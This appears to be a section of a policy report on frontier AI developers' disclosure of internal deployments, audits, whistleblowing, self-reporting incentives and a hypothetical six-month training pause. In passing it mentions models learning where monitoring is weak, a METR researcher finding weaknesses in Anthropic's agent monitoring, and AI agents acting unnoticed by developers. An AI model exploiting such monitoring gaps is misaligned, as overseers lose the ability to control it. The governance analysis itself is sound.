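California and New York already require summaries of the risks from internal use, but give little detail about what the summaries should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what they should include for any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or writing training data, even if customers can use the same model.

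| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; their share of the computing used to run models in-house | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Use | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Rivals copy working methods; the public or regulators object |
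| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Attackers, or the models, learn where the weaknesses are |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | The company looks careless, or avoids examining itself |

If a company won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, the differences in ability between its internal and public models, the safeguards it uses, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

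Charnock and colleagues would limit most of the risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Some details could also become public after a short delay. Developers should then be more willing to report, since rivals would learn much less from a summary. A regulator could still dislike what it reads, but they accept that risk because a company benefits from finding weaknesses early. They also accept other risks, such as a company using a competitor's poor practices to excuse its own or treating the list as the most it ever has to disclose.

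A developer could still understate the danger. Charnock and colleagues think it has little incentive to, because officials can later hold its published safety framework against it. Their argument is convincing for outright lies, but less so for vague answers or for a developer that fears an order to stop. Some outside checks have begun. In 2026, METR compared the risks from internal models at four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all of which let it examine their strongest ones.

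The list leaves out the facts that would best show whether rules are driving models out of public view. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has lasted, but gave these questions lower priority. Both seem worth including. If a regulator knew when staff began using each model and when the public gained access, it could measure the gap before and after a new rule. A company could supply these two dates per model with almost no effort, and could publish them after release without revealing much to its rivals.

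Somebody also has to check that the public summary matches the confidential version. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to justify each cut and send the full text to a federal official. Under the more demanding test in Anthropic's framework, someone who reads only the public report should judge the level of risk similarly to someone who has seen everything. An independent evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the cuts were appropriate.

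Developers might disclose more if they got something in return, as inventors do when they apply for a patent. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and help with security in exchange for information about internal models. Frontier companies need both, but a government that provides them may become reluctant to criticise the companies it helps.

### How much should everyone see?

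In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, recommends publishing nearly all frontier research, including code and training methods, rather than only summaries. The weights would stay in secure data centres, where anyone could pay to run experiments.

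This would remove a major reason for secrecy, because a company gains little from racing to find a better method if its rivals see it immediately. Many more people could also check whether a model was safe, whereas officials with confidential reports may have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate.

The drawback is that secret projects elsewhere could use the same methods. The plan gives rough guesses of how much would leak under each arrangement.

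| Arrangement | What leaves the data centre | Share of new methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Public research | Almost everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered reports | Reports with sensitive parts removed, and what researchers remember | About 47% |
| Sealed research | Finished models, but no researchers or reports | About 14% |

A fourth option bans large-scale AI research, so there are no new methods to leak. The plan favours public research on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, but it states that its writers are not security experts. If its guesses are roughly right, filtering the reports prevents less than a third of the leaks, because people remember what they have seen. That weakens the case for keeping methods secret from the public, but not the case for protecting weights, which nobody can memorise.

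The plan also assumes that the United States and China have agreed to verify each other's work. Without such an agreement, publishing every method would help any developer that wanted to race, so confidential reports with public summaries are the better choice for a country acting alone.

### Making it pay to test and to own up

A duty to disclose can discourage testing, as Polinsky and Shavell showed for product risks. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar problem with companies' internal rules, where a company may avoid examining its own practices if it has to publish what it finds. A duty to test reverses this incentive because companies that don't test break the law.

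The duty must specify which abilities to test, when, and how much effort to put into the testing, or a weak test will satisfy it. But detailed rules go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend two existing tests of AI research and programming, but note that they are hard to run reliably and that the best models may soon score too highly for the results to be useful. An agency that can update the list of tests would work better than a law that names them, provided the agency has staff who understand the tests.

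Testing reveals dangers, but a developer that has broken a rule may still keep quiet about it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that an offender will confess if the penalty for confessing is no higher than the penalty for getting caught without confessing, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a $10 million fine and a 20 per cent chance of detection, silence costs $2 million on average, so a developer will report itself if the fine for doing so is $2 million or less.

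At exactly $2 million, breaking the rule costs the same on average as it did before, so the discount doesn't encourage violations. Inspectors also needn't investigate anyone who has confessed, though this saves little effort when there are so few frontier developers. A bigger benefit is that the regulator learns about the problem early, perhaps in time to limit the harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit for toxic spills.

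However, the developers best at hiding have the least reason to confess. If one of them knows it has only a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, silence costs it $500,000 on average, so it won't pay $2 million to confess. The regulator could lower the fine for confessing to $500,000, but then every other developer could break the rule and confess for a quarter of the previous cost. Lower penalties for confessing therefore work best alongside something that makes detection more likely. They also don't help if a developer doesn't realise it has broken a rule, which could well happen when AI agents act in ways their developer doesn't notice.

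### Auditors and employees

Outside auditors make detection more likely, provided they can see unreleased models. The U.S. House bill would require yearly audits of large developers. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. The organisation would have to cover internal use, and it could ask for unredacted documents, staff interviews and access to systems. At least every six months, it would send the same report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down first.

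An auditor that depends on a developer for income may go easy on it. The bill forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and an auditor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. But good auditors are scarce, and each one who sees a company's secrets could leak them. Outside audits can still be worthwhile, even for a careful company. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

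Employees know about projects that an auditor may not know to ask about. METR wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers, and Anthropic's framework would bar companies from punishing staff who report in good faith or restricting such reports by contract. In the earlier example of a secret project, 20 employees each had a 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities, and the overall chance of detection was 47 per cent. If better protection raised each employee's chance to 5 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 71 per cent.

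A company could respond by telling fewer people. If only eight employees know, the chance of detection falls back to 47 per cent. But a frontier project with eight people would be slow, and slowing secret work is useful even if nobody exposes it. Protecting whistleblowers also has drawbacks, since staff may misunderstand what they have seen or reveal trade secrets unrelated to safety. A confidential channel to the regulator limits the damage in both cases.

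### Rules for companies instead of models

Training compute is a convenient trigger for regulation, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out, but Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on pre-training would weaken as developers found other ways to improve their models. A developer can also split its work among several models, each below the threshold.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A company covered by such a law gains nothing by keeping one model slightly smaller or unreleased, because its duties cover everything it does. However, the law may burden a large company's harmless projects and miss dangerous ones at a small company.

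A rule against hiding AI development shouldn't exempt companies for lack of revenue, because a developer that withholds all its models has no sales. Most of the House bill's duties apply only to companies with both revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. A start-up that spends $2 billion a year on AI research and sells nothing would escape most of those duties, as it would most of the duties in California and New York, though it would still have to report serious incidents. Anthropic's framework would cover the start-up if it had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, because it applies to developers of such models that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

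Companies could also regulate each other. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a proposal for an industry body, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Rivals understand each other's work better than officials do and have a reason to object if one of them cheats. But they may all prefer weak rules, and an industry body could make it easier to agree on them.

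### A six-month pause

Suppose a country bans all training above 10²⁶ FLOP from January to June. One developer there has 100,000 H100 chips. It has a finished model, A, which staff already use but the public can't. It also has a larger model, B, halfway through training and already above the threshold.

If the ban is the only rule, the developer has to stop B but can still keep A to itself and use it for research, train any number of smaller models, and look for better training methods. At the slower of the rates researchers estimate, the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. By the end of June, a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit, would achieve what took about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in January. The developer would make considerable progress in private while outsiders saw a pause.

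If the other remedies also apply, the developer has to declare A and B before the pause and say when staff began using A. It has to test A within 60 days, and its researchers can't use A for AI research until A passes. The limit on training covers the whole company and includes post-training, so splitting a large run into smaller ones doesn't avoid it. The limit also falls as methods improve, to about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of June. The House bill would let officials raise its own compute threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't make the same adjustment.

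If A passes its test, the developer can sell it from the start of March. The public then has the company's best working model, and the internal–public gap stays closed while B is frozen. Without the pause, the developer might have finished B by then and moved ahead again. A pause on training can therefore make development more visible, as long as developers can still release what they have already built. If A fails, the public and the company's own AI researchers both have to wait.

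A developer could still finish B secretly. In six months, 100,000 chips provide about 437 million chip-hours, and another 10²⁶ FLOP of training takes about 70 million. If auditors can account for more than 84 per cent of the chips' time, too little remains for a run of that size. For a company with a million chips, they would have to account for more than 98 per cent, so the largest developers need the closest checks.

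The developer also has less reason to cheat than it would under a total pause. In the earlier payoff example, secret work was worth 60 and a total pause left nothing lawful to do, so with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the fine had to exceed 300 to deter secret work. If selling A and running smaller experiments are worth 40, a fine above 100 is enough.

| Form of hiding | What counters it | What remains |
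|---|---|---|
| Keeping A secret | Declaration and reports on internal use | The public sees only a summary if A stays in-house |
| Using A to build its successor | Ban on research use until A passes its test | Research by people and older models |
| Avoiding tests of A | Duty to test, with an outside evaluator | Dangers that the tests miss |
| Splitting a large run into smaller ones | Company-wide limit that falls over time | Methods that improve faster than expected |
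| Describing training as work for customers | Audits of chip time | Runs smaller than the auditors' margin of error |
| Finishing B in secret | Auditors, whistleblowers and lower fines for confessing | A small, loyal team that expects not to get caught |
| Restarting early or without telling anyone | Duty to announce the restart the same day | Secret restarts that auditors miss |
| Moving the work abroad or to the military | Duties that follow the company and its affiliates | Other companies, other countries and any military exemption |

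The last row is the hardest for one country to deal with. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the AI Futures Project's view that about 99 per cent of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. But if the open projects are paused, a secret project might catch up in six months, so a country that pauses alone has to keep the pause short or persuade others to join it.
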